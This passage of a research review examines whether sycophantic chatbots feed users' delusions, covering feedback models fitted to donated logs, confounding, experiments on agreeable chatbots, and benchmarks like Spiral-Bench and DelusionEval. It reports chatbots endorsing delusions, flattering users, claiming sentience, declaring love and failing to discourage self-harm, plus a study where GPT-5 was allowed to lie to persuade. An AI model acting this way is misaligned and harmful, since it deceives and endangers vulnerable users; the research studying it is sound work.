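The rates on the right must match the probabilities on the left. With the average estimates, they match only when about 11% of the chatbot's messages and 7% of the user's contain endorsements. At those rates, the combined feedback gain is about 0.4, well below the threshold of 1, so a burst of endorsements dies away and the average conversation doesn't tip.

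The result changes if the chatbot's self-influence is stronger:

| Chatbot's self-influence | Chatbot's stable rate | Tipping point | User's stable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 (average) | 11% | none | 7% |
| 1.63 (one standard deviation higher) | 16% or 92% | 38% | 8% or 19% |
| 2.02 (two standard deviations higher) | 98% | none | 20% |

Two stable states exist only when the self-influence is between about 1.46 and 1.74. If nothing else varied between people, roughly a fifth would be in that range and another tenth above it, where only the high rate is stable. The published decay rates have just two decimal places, and rounding alone can move these shares by a few percentage points.

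In this calculation, the chatbot's text tips into a persistently delusional state, which is different from the user's belief tipping. When the chatbot's rate jumps from 16% to 92%, the user's rises only from 8% to 19%. The user's self-influence of 3.00 can't create two states on its own, because a change in log-odds changes a probability by at most a quarter as much. That caps the gain at 0.75, below the 1 needed for two states.

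Even the chatbot's two states would be unstable in practice. Averages leave out the randomness of single messages, and the chatbot's influence on itself effectively lasts only a few replies. With self-influence at 1.63, two endorsing replies in a row are enough to move it from the low state past the tipping point, and four in a row without an endorsement bring it back from the high state. In a conversation of thousands of messages, it would cross the tipping point many times by chance, which is more like a topic that comes and goes than a lasting conversion.

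A high rate of endorsement doesn't require two stable states either. If the self-influence is average but the chatbot's baseline is one standard deviation higher, there is a single stable state, with endorsements in about 85% of the chatbot's messages. A log in which the chatbot endorses a delusion in nearly every reply could therefore reflect a high baseline just as well as tipping.

The calculation also underpredicts endorsements. It puts them in 11% of the chatbot's messages and 7% of the user's, but the actual shares across all messages were 28.6% and 15.3%. Part of the gap arises because a few people with high settings raise the overall average, endorsements come in clusters that long-run averages smooth out, and many conversations are too short to reach a steady rate. Because the strengths of influence were estimated from only 19 people, the calculation can show at most that tipping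 in the chatbot's output is possible for some users but not typical.

### From prediction to cause

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test for whether one series of events helps to forecast another. The first series "Granger-causes" the second if its past improves forecasts of the second beyond what the second's own past provides. Despite the name, this doesn't show that the first causes the second, just as a falling barometer helps to forecast rain without causing it.

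The case that chatbots drive users' delusions has four steps:

1. Causes come before their effects, so if the chatbot's endorsements influence the user, they should help to predict the user's later ones.
2. They do help to predict them, even after allowing for the user's own earlier endorsements.
3. Nothing else accounts for the extra predictive value.
4. Therefore the chatbot's endorsements make the user's more likely, and because the user also influences the chatbot, the two form a loop.

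Few people would dispute the first step, and the comparison of the two models supports the second for these 19 users. The argument depends on the third. Mehta and colleagues use "influence" to mean statistical dependence over time, and they acknowledge that unmeasured causes could produce it. They summarize the results as "consistent with feedback loops". They used this kind of evidence because trying to induce delusions in an experiment would be highly unethical.

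An unmeasured cause is the most serious threat. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) explains that if a hidden factor affects one series after two steps and another after four, the first will seem to drive the second, although neither affects the other.

In a chat log, the hidden factor could be a worsening illness, a run of sleepless nights or a divorce. Suppose a user has equal numbers of good and bad days, and the chatbot's replies have no effect on the user. On bad days, 40% of the user's messages and 60% of the chatbot's endorse a delusion. On good days, 2% and 5% do. When the user's last message did not endorse the delusion, the next one will do so about 35% of the time if the chatbot's reply endorsed it, and about 10% of the time if the reply didn't. The chatbot's reply predicts the user's next message because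 both are more likely to endorse the delusion on a bad day. Taking into account more of the user's earlier messages would shrink the gap but not necessarily close it.

Nielsen and Osler hypothesize that many of the cases in the press are acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear abruptly, often without an obvious trigger, and clear up within weeks or even days. If they are right, a chat log kept during the illness would show such a pattern, with both the user and the chatbot endorsing the delusions more and then less, even if the chatbot only followed the user's lead.

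Illness could also lead to heavy chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* presents it as equally plausible that already vulnerable people take up intensive chatbot use, which then makes their condition worse. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old with what they consider new-onset psychosis, but say it is unclear how many of the anecdotal reports in general involve a new illness and how many involve an existing one getting worse.

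The different strengths of the pathways don't establish whether the user or the chatbot is leading. Friends resemble one another partly because they influence each other and partly because similar people become friends. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that when both processes occur, unequal regression coefficients in the two directions can't identify which effects are causal. Users also select their chatbots, though not quite as people select friends. They can choose a model, specify a personality and regenerate a reply until they like it.

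Labeling errors can also make the chatbot seem more influential than it is. If the labeler misses a user's endorsement of a delusion and the chatbot endorses it in reply, the reply can seem to predict the user's next endorsement, even though the user had already endorsed the delusion. The labeler also reads the three preceding messages for context, so a delusional chatbot reply might make it more likely to flag an ambiguous user message. Part of the measured influence would then be the reply's effect on the labeler, not on the user. Researchers could check this by relabeling a sample of user messages with the chatbot's replies hidden.

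The reset between conversations distorts the results in the other direction. A user who went to bed convinced by a chatbot is still convinced when they open a new chat in the morning, but the model starts again from zero and counts whatever the user carried over as part of their baseline. The model therefore largely misses the slow, cumulative influence that worries people most, and could understate how much the chatbot contributes. It misses cross-session memory for the same reason. Within a conversation, influence fades by the message rather than by the hour, so it fades as much between two messages ten seconds apart as between two messages on either side of a night's sleep.

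These objections matter most for reinforcement, the only one of the four pathways that runs from the chatbot to the user. A chatbot's replies depend on the text it receives, so some mirroring and self-consistency must be real, even if a shared topic inflates the estimates. Researchers can also test both safely by editing an endorsement out of a log and regenerating the next reply.

### Old delusions and new technology

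Skeptics doubt that reinforcement matters much, because people with delusions have always borrowed from the technology around them. In 1810, a London physician described James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed that a gas-powered "air loom" controlled his mind. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces such beliefs from Matthews to the present. In Slovenian psychiatric records covering more than a century, delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. In an American clinic between 2016 and 2024, 104 of 201 patients had delusions involving technology, and the odds of such a theme rose by about 15% a year.

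Some patients had delusions about the internet without having used it. Using the internet can't have caused those delusions, so the theme of a delusion is poor evidence of its cause. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, draw a similar lesson from the fact that people with psychosis have long included books, films and music in their delusions, though they accept that a sycophantic chatbot may reinforce psychotic thinking.

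Nielsen and Osler describe delusions about chatbots as "old wine in new bottles", a phrase from an earlier debate about technology and delusions. They argue that only the content of a delusion (such as a chatbot or an air loom) is new, not its form (such as persecution or grandiosity). They add that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, the enormous number of users should have produced far more cases. That is a reasonable argument against chatbots being a common cause of new illness. It is a weaker argument against chatbots prolonging or strengthening delusions, because that would add few new patients.

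Mehta and colleagues built the reduced model to represent the skeptical view. They acknowledge that an encouraging reply doesn't prove harm, because a user might have held on to the delusion even if the chatbot had disagreed. Doctors have long known that contradicting a patient's delusion rarely cures it. Mehta and colleagues respond that the full model fits better, but a skeptic can attribute the better fit to a hidden cause, as the example of good and bad days shows.

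Their other reply concerns what makes a delusion harmful. They cite a 2004 study by Peters and colleagues in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher for delusional ideas than the average psychotic patient. The patients were more preoccupied with their ideas, more convinced of them and more distressed by them. A chatbot that keeps bringing a delusion back might turn a harmless odd idea into a consuming one, even if the idea was the user's own. This shifts the disagreement from where delusions come from, where the skeptics' case is strongest, to how long they last. But the model only counts endorsements, which reflect preoccupation better than conviction and don't measure distress.

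Augustin and colleagues point out that the historical parallel also leaves out the chatbot's part in building the delusion. A chatbot replies to its user, which Matthews's air loom never did. This gives chatbots a means of influence that earlier technologies lacked, but the comparison doesn't show how often it makes a difference.

Hospital records support a little of both views. In the Vanderbilt study, as many patients had delusions about AI with no documented chatbot use as had AI psychosis, as the skeptics would expect. John Torous, who devised the study's categories, told the Harvard Gazette that it is very hard to prove a chatbot set off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis. But the timing of the cases hints that GPT-4o may have contributed. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that 24 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis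 came after the release of the sycophantic model in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have. Chatbot use and awareness among doctors were also growing quickly, so the excess may have little to do with that particular model.

Changes to the chatbots could provide a better test. When a company replaces or retunes a model, the change affects huge numbers of users on a date unrelated to their health. If users' endorsements fell soon after a less agreeable version was released, a worsening illness or a private crisis would be an unlikely explanation, since these don't start or end for everyone at once. News coverage and distress over losing a familiar chatbot would still complicate the comparison, and the test would need many more dated logs than researchers have now.

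## Experiments that follow people's beliefs turn by turn

Unlike donated logs, experiments can show how different chatbot replies affect what users believe, because researchers assign the replies at random. Researchers can also ask people what they believe instead of inferring it from their messages. But most of these experiments last minutes rather than weeks, and they cover topics like gun control or a quarrel rather than secret messages or new laws of physics.

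### Large early movement, then a partial return

In the persuasion experiment by Moore and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 tried to change people's minds while they repeatedly rated a claim from 0 to 100. The model argued for the claim if a person's first rating was 50 or below, and against it if the rating was higher. The researchers told the model to defend only its assigned side and allowed it to lie. Most conversations were fixed at four turns, apparently four messages from each side, and a typical participant finished in about nine minutes.

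When GPT-5 argued for a side, people moved significantly further toward it than a control group that rated one claim while chatting about something unrelated. This was true on standard debate topics, in spoken conversations and on decisions from participants' own lives, such as whether to leave a stressful job. The control group had only nine people, though.

The most important result here is that the 84 people who discussed whether social media make people stupid fell into two groups, so their average shift of 23 points toward GPT-5's side describes neither. In one group of 44, beliefs barely moved and ended an average of 4 points closer. The other 40 moved a lot early on, drifted partway back and ended an average of 44 points closer.

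The two groups may not be different kinds of people. Starting points may explain part of the difference, since someone who starts at 90 can move 90 points toward the model's side, 40 more than someone who starts at 50. People with higher first ratings were more likely to be in the group that moved. People whose conversations contained more emotional appeals were also more likely to be in that group, but GPT-5 may have used more of these appeals with people who were already responding to them.

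The partial return is harder to dismiss. In the simplest feedback equations, a belief under constant conditions never reverses direction, so something else must have changed during the conversation. GPT-5 may have used its best argument first. Participants may have needed a few minutes to think of objections, or some may have overreacted in their first rating and then corrected it. The curve averages 40 people, so it could also combine some who returned most of the way with others who didn't return at all. Still, the curve is direct evidence that people's stated beliefs can rise and partly fall back within one conversation.

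### Why this says little about weeks of agreement

GPT-5 always argued against the participant's initial leaning, or for the claim if the participant started at exactly 50. The participant's old reasons could therefore have caused the partial return toward the initial belief. A sycophantic chatbot argues for the view the user already leans toward, so the user's old reasons support the same view as its replies. Any return would need another cause, such as the user's remaining doubts, a skeptical friend or an event that contradicts the belief.

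The experiment also left out the feedback that makes a tipping point possible. GPT-5 took a side based on the participant's first rating and kept it however far the participant's belief moved. A chatbot that agrees more strongly as the user becomes more certain might produce a quite different curve.

Each participant also read at most about 200 words of argument, because GPT-5's messages had a limit of 300 characters. That is about the length of one average reply to Allan Brooks, who received more than 5,000 replies. The experiment ended with the final survey, so it can't show whether people kept drifting back the next day.

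Moore and colleagues recommend studying longer relationships, in which trust and a shared history can develop. Their method would suit such a study well. No experiment yet combines repeated ratings with an agreeable chatbot.

### What agreement does in a single conversation

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to chatbots that agree with them to different degrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them talked to a chatbot that endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half talked to one that disapproved.

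Afterward, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. Telling readers that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but didn't protect them from its influence.

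People trusted the endorsing chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, but the researchers didn't track whether they came back, so the "dependence" in the title is weaker than it may sound. The study also had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. The one-point difference could therefore mean that endorsement made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or both.

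*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), can separate the two. Its three experiments had 3,285 participants. In the first experiment, participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). Some talked to ordinary GPT-4o, some to a version told to validate their views, and some to a version told to question them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

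According to Tech Policy Press, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme than in the control group. Ordinary GPT-4o didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The last experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately, using some chatbots that supported or challenged people with facts and others that did so without facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This supports the Chandra model's assumption that agreeable replies change beliefs by acting as evidence. Validation could still affect beliefs over weeks by keeping people in the conversation, where they see more one-sided facts.

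These effects are small, and their importance depends on whether they add up across conversations. If each daily conversation made a view another 2.7 points more extreme, two weeks would move it by 38 points. If the effect wore off overnight, the view would be only 2.7 points more extreme after two weeks of conversations. An experiment with one conversation per person can't distinguish these possibilities.

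### When talking to a sycophantic chatbot brings people together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports a result that most experts didn't expect. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how to update a probability. People first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic.

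The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided without help. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

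In the more sycophantic version, the 29-point gap rose to 59 points. This chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't push them significantly further apart compared with no chatbot.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Endorses the user's actions | Chatbot that disapproves | Users feel more in the right, by 1 point out of 7 |
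| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about pets | Attitudes 2.7 points more extreme |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary GPT-4o | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Ordinary | No chat | Choices 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Told to be more sycophantic | No chat | No significant difference |

### How all these results can hold

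The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. The information in a chatbot's replies tends to move people with opposite leanings toward the same answer, while the slant of those replies moves each person back toward their own side.

Suppose two people start 10 points from the middle, on opposite sides. An ordinary chatbot's information moves each of them 4 points inward, and its slant toward their existing views moves them 2 points outward, so they end up 8 points from the middle. If a more sycophantic chatbot's slant moves them 4 points outward, they stay at 10. A third chatbot, which leaves out every inconvenient fact, might move them to 13. In this example, people end up more extreme with a more sycophantic chatbot than with a less sycophantic one, but the ordinary chatbot still leaves them less extreme than if they hadn't used a chatbot.

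The balance between information and slant also depends on the topic. A chatbot has a lot of information about investing that the user may lack, but it has only the user's account of a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that their endorsing chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. A private delusion is probably more like the quarrel, because almost everything the chatbot has to go on comes from the user, which would leave little information to offset the slant.

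The studies also measured the chatbots' behavior differently. Cheng and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it affirmed the user's actions, while Conlon and Schwardmann looked at which arguments the chatbot raised, how agreeable it was and how much it flattered.

Another explanation, from Conlon and Schwardmann, is that users expect some sycophancy and allow for it, so only more sycophancy than they are used to would mislead them. In support, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users did, although regular users may differ in other ways. People can recognize strong sycophancy when asked about it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference.

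But people can notice that a chatbot keeps agreeing with them and, instead of discounting its agreement, conclude that they must be right. Participants in the Rathje experiments viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Those in the Cheng experiments often called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair". In terms of the Chandra model, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants behaved more like warned users, while those in the Rathje and Cheng experiments behaved more like naive ones.

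Findings also conflict on whether people like agreeable chatbots. Cheng's participants preferred the agreeable chatbot, but participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people prefer agreement to disapproval but find extreme agreement tiresome.

These experiments also show that growing confidence alone isn't enough to tell whether a conversation is doing harm. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more confident in their decisions, and on questions with correct answers they were also more accurate. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, people grew more confident but less likely to find the right answer.

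None of the three sets of experiments on agreement recorded beliefs between messages, so they show the direction and rough size of the change over a conversation, but not how people's beliefs shifted from one message to the next.

### How much contradiction reverses a belief

In *The Affective Tipping Point*, an older experimental study, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) looked for the point at which contrary information begins to weaken a favorable opinion. They recruited 207 people in Iowa for a simulated primary election and analyzed the results of 189. Participants had 25 minutes to read about four fictional candidates from their own party, choosing items from a changing list of headlines. After about seven minutes, they named a favorite and rated every candidate from 0 to 100. They rated the candidates again twice during the campaign and once after voting.

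After the first rating, the software altered 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the available information about each participant's favorite to clash with the participant's own views. It randomly assigned each participant to one of these five groups. For example, a supporter of abortion rights might learn that their favorite opposed abortion.

The favorite's rating rose slightly in the 0% and 10% groups, didn't change significantly in the 20% group, and fell only in the 40% and 80% groups. If people simply weighed the evidence, every increase in unwelcome information should have lowered the rating. Redlawsk and colleagues then fitted a curve relating ratings to the share of unwelcome information each person had actually seen. Ratings improved until this share reached about 13%, where the published coefficients imply a rating about 7.5 points above the level expected with no unwelcome information.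 Ratings then declined, returning to that level at about 28%.

Redlawsk and colleagues think that people at first defend a favorite candidate by recalling the candidate's good points, until growing anxiety makes them take the bad news seriously. Some of their other data fit this explanation. People took about 7% longer to read unwelcome items than welcome ones of the same length. Those who saw a little bad news later remembered more good things about their favorite than those who saw none. Confidence in the final vote fell as bad news increased, but it was higher again among people who saw the most. Fewer than one in five of that group still voted for their original favorite.

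The decline under heavy contradiction is well supported, but the initial rise is less certain. The equation's term for the rise has a *p*-value of 0.09, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the three groups with the least bad news didn't differ significantly from one another. Earlier experiments by Redlawsk and by Taber and Lodge also found that contrary information can strengthen an opinion, but the 13% and 28% figures come from this one experiment. Redlawsk and colleagues say that the existence of a threshold matters more than its exact location.

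This is the top of a smooth curve that compares people who saw different amounts of bad news, so it is also not a tipping point in the sense used here, and "reversal threshold" would be a more accurate name. The experiment did not test whether a rating had two stable levels, or whether it would have stayed low if the bad news had stopped.

Even so, the idea could matter for chatbot users. If a little contradiction strengthens a belief, a single skeptical comment from a relative could backfire, while sustained contradiction from several sources might work. A chatbot's agreeable replies would also make the threshold harder to reach. After 100 supportive messages, a user would have to read 39 contrary ones for the contrary share to reach 28%. The figure of 39 is only an illustration, because someone who has liked a fictional politician for seven minutes has much less to defend than someone who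 has spent weeks on a theory.

### Trials that last weeks

Brooks's spiral lasted about three weeks, so a trial would need to run at least that long to cover a similar one. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues. The type of chatbot people were assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use their chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways, but the researchers hadn't assigned how much each person used it.

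None of those outcomes measures how strongly someone believes a particular claim. A participant could have become convinced of a false theory during the four weeks without affecting the results, unless the belief also made them lonelier or more dependent.

Even a trial that measured beliefs would probably not include a severe case. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 people would include, on average, fewer than one such person in a given week. Long trials are better suited to studying small changes in ordinary beliefs, including whether the effects of daily conversations accumulate or fade.

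The best evidence on whether belief changes fade comes from research that used chatbots to weaken false beliefs. Moore and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, as evidence that the effects of such conversations can last for weeks. This is compatible with the partial return within minutes, because a belief could move back a little at first and then remain stable.

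But after a chatbot argues someone out of a conspiracy theory, news reports and most other people will tend to support the new view in the following weeks. Someone talked into a false belief will meet more contradiction, at least if they still read the news and see friends. The false belief might therefore fade faster than the correction did, or it might last just as long because the user avoids anyone who disagrees. Moore and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues whose title states that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies. Follow-up ratings in experiments of that kind would test more directly how long false beliefs last.

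### Experiments that researchers can ethically run

The most direct experiment would assign healthy people to a highly sycophantic chatbot for a month and see who developed a delusion, but no ethics board should approve it. Moore and colleagues used the usual safeguards in their persuasion experiment: informed consent, the right to stop at any time and a full explanation afterward. These are reasonable when the worst likely outcome is a changed opinion about social media, but they are not enough when participants could develop a delusion.

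Telling participants the truth at the end of a study offers less protection in research on tipping points. The risk is greatest if false beliefs can tip, because the correction might then not restore participants' earlier views.

Researchers have limited the harm to participants in several ways. According to the preprint of the Cheng study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants discussed relatively low-stakes conflicts to minimize distress, and ambiguous ones so that their judgments could change. Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle, and Redlawsk and colleagues invented their candidates, so nobody left with a false belief about a real politician.

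Researchers could also give half of a group of daily chatbot users a less sycophantic version for two months, so that nobody gets a chatbot worse than their usual one. Everyone would rate a few of their own beliefs each week. If the two groups' beliefs gradually separated, that would mean the effects of agreement accumulate. Returning everyone to their usual chatbot for a third month would show whether the difference disappeared. But the researchers would have to step in if someone became seriously unwell, which would cut short the most informative trajectories.

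Researchers could also set a limit in advance, for example by ending the conversation and correcting a false claim once a participant's rating of it passed 80%. That would protect participants, but researchers wouldn't see what happens above 80%, including whether the belief would have levelled off or kept rising.

Using harmless topics also limits what experiments can show. If attitudes jump only on topics that people care about, as the cusp model predicts, an experiment on a number puzzle or an invented politician could show only gradual change even if beliefs about a soulmate or a life's work tip. The personal decisions in the persuasion experiment are a possible compromise. Participants chose decisions that felt important to them, and a language model screened out any that seemed unsafe to discuss.

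## Simulated users and replayed conversations

Researchers can let a simulated user's delusion deepen without hurting anyone, and can run the same conversation hundreds of times. Usually one language model plays the user while another replies, so the two sides can influence each other, but neither is a person. Researchers can also replay a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. This keeps the user's own words, but the user never reacts to the new reply, so researchers can't observe a feedback loop.

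### Users built from Reddit posts

Shimgekar and colleagues based simulated users on 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums such as r/Paranoia and r/Depersonalization. For comparison, they chose people with similar writing habits from forums such as r/Cooking. They gave GPT-5-nano, a small language model, five of a person's posts and had it write short messages in the same style. Each simulated user exchanged messages with GPT-5 or a small LLaMA or Qwen model for 34 turns. DelusionScore, the classifier described earlier, rated from 0 to 1 how closely each turn resembled posts from the first set of forums.

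In another set of conversations, the chatbot also received the score of the user's latest message before each reply. The table shows the average change in score per turn.

| Chatbot | Comparison users | Users from delusion-related forums | Same users, chatbot told the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.013 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| LLaMA-8B | −0.014 | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.017 |

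The paper's text gives a steeper decline for the comparison users, about −0.018, but in the same direction. The direction also held in conversations of 20 and 50 turns.

With GPT-5, the score can't have risen steadily by 0.021 per turn over all 34 turns. It averaged 0.75, so a straight line with that slope would end at about 1.1, above the maximum of 1. Either the score levelled off or the slope is per round, in which case the average rose from about 0.58 to 0.92.

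Some of the rise may also come from changes of subject. Shimgekar and colleagues sorted the messages into 11 themes, such as surveillance and doubts about reality. With GPT-5, the score rose by 0.006 to 0.013 per turn within each theme, less than the overall rise of 0.021 per turn. The pattern was the same for the other two chatbots. The conversations may have moved from low-scoring themes to high-scoring ones, which would raise the overall score faster than the score within any theme.

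The best evidence that the chatbot's replies mattered comes from the conversations in which it received the score, because the simulated users were the same and only the chatbot's input differed. But the researchers applied the classifier to every turn, so the averages may include the chatbot's own messages. If they do, a more cautious chatbot would lower the averages even if the simulated user hadn't changed.

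### Four kinds of trajectory in a clinical audit

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots with 30 simulated users. Each user had a vulnerability, such as psychosis or mania, and an aim, such as getting a belief confirmed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users in 810 conversations of up to ten rounds, and language models rated on a scale from 1 to 10 how concerning the chatbots' replies were.

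The researchers then used k-means clustering to sort the conversations into four groups:

- *Low risk*: the ratings hardly rose.
- *Gradual escalation*: the replies became more concerning round by round.
- *Early escalation*: concerning replies appeared after the first round and continued.
- *Recovery*: the ratings rose and then fell.

These groups resemble some of the shapes a belief trajectory can take, but they describe the chatbot's behavior, not the user's belief. The data may not fall naturally into four groups, since k-means always returns the number of groups requested.

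The design also favored escalation. Claude had instructions to provoke a safety failure, and the conversation ended as soon as Claude judged that it had succeeded. The last reply was therefore likely to be among the worst, and any recovery that might have followed is missing.

The model's ratings are fairly reliable. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of replies, their ratings correlated more strongly with the model's (0.49) than with one another's (0.41). Neither correlation is high, so the trajectory of a single conversation is much less certain than an average over many conversations.

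Replies became concerning fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot, with an average rating of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 was the worst. Because Anthropic's models had also played the users and rated the replies, the team retested Claude with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's rating rose to 1.9, still below every other chatbot's original rating.

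### Spiral-Bench and the chat window

Spiral-Bench, which the independent researcher Sam Paech released in 2025, publicly ranks chatbots by how they handle an impressionable user. Kimi K2, an openly available language model, plays the user for 20 rounds, starting with one of 30 messages about topics such as conspiracies or a new theory. GPT-5 grades each reply for behaviors including pushback, flattery and reinforcing delusions. At launch, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored over 86 points, where higher is safer, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

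The newsletter post *AI Craziness Notes* objects that Spiral-Bench treats every claim of AI consciousness as risky. The reported cases typically involve the claim that one particular chat has "awoken", but whether language models in general are conscious is an open question. A chatbot could therefore lose points for discussing that philosophical question reasonably.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether such tests reflect what people see. Automated tests usually reach a model through an API, an interface for software, while most people use the ChatGPT website or app. The researchers took 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages and ran each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and on the website, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 rounds each. Research assistants copied every message across by hand for the website conversations.

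GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which showed more harmful behavior on the website. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most in the fourth round and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is better for a user whose condition is getting worse.

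Results can also go out of date within weeks. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behavior on the same opening messages. In October, Kirgis and colleagues found the reverse under the same model name. A score for "GPT-5" therefore means little without the exact version, the interface and the date. A sudden change in a donated conversation log could also come from an unannounced update.

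### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations from the donated logs. They cut the logs of 18 users into stretches of up to 20 messages and kept 677, 589 of them unique, in which a particular behavior was common. At each user message, a new model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, but its replies never became part of the conversation.

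GPT-5.1 checked the replies for 16 behaviors. The table shows four of these behaviors for the newest large model tested from each of four companies, for GPT-4o, and for the original replies. Higher is better in the last column.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
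| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

The original replies are a misleading baseline. Most came from GPT-4o, but when GPT-4o answered the same messages again, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. Moore and colleagues had deliberately picked stretches where the original replies were bad, and a second attempt at an unusually bad reply will usually be better. The original users may also have used a different version of GPT-4o, or one with memory of earlier chats.

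GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o did in the rerun, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so substantially less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed them only slightly less often than GPT-4o, and Grok 4.20 much more often. Newer models weren't always safer, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 endorsed delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Companies have since released models that the test doesn't cover.

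A replay also puts a model into a conversation it might never have reached by itself. A chatbot that would have questioned a user's theory in the second round may have to respond after another model has praised the theory in about nine replies. Its score therefore reflects how well it recovers from bad replies, which is close to the test Mehta and colleagues recommended, but not how often it would start a spiral.

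### What a longer history does

Twenty messages is very short compared with the reported cases. Moore and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.4 more of the original conversation before each test. With 350 additional messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

A longer history usually contains more bad replies for the chatbot to imitate, so the researchers adjusted for how often earlier replies had shown the same kind of behavior. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviors by about 4 percentage points, and the rate of behaviors such as declaring love or friendship by about 6. Sycophancy didn't change detectably. Short tests may therefore make chatbots look safer than they are in long conversations, but nobody knows whether the increase continues over thousands of messages.

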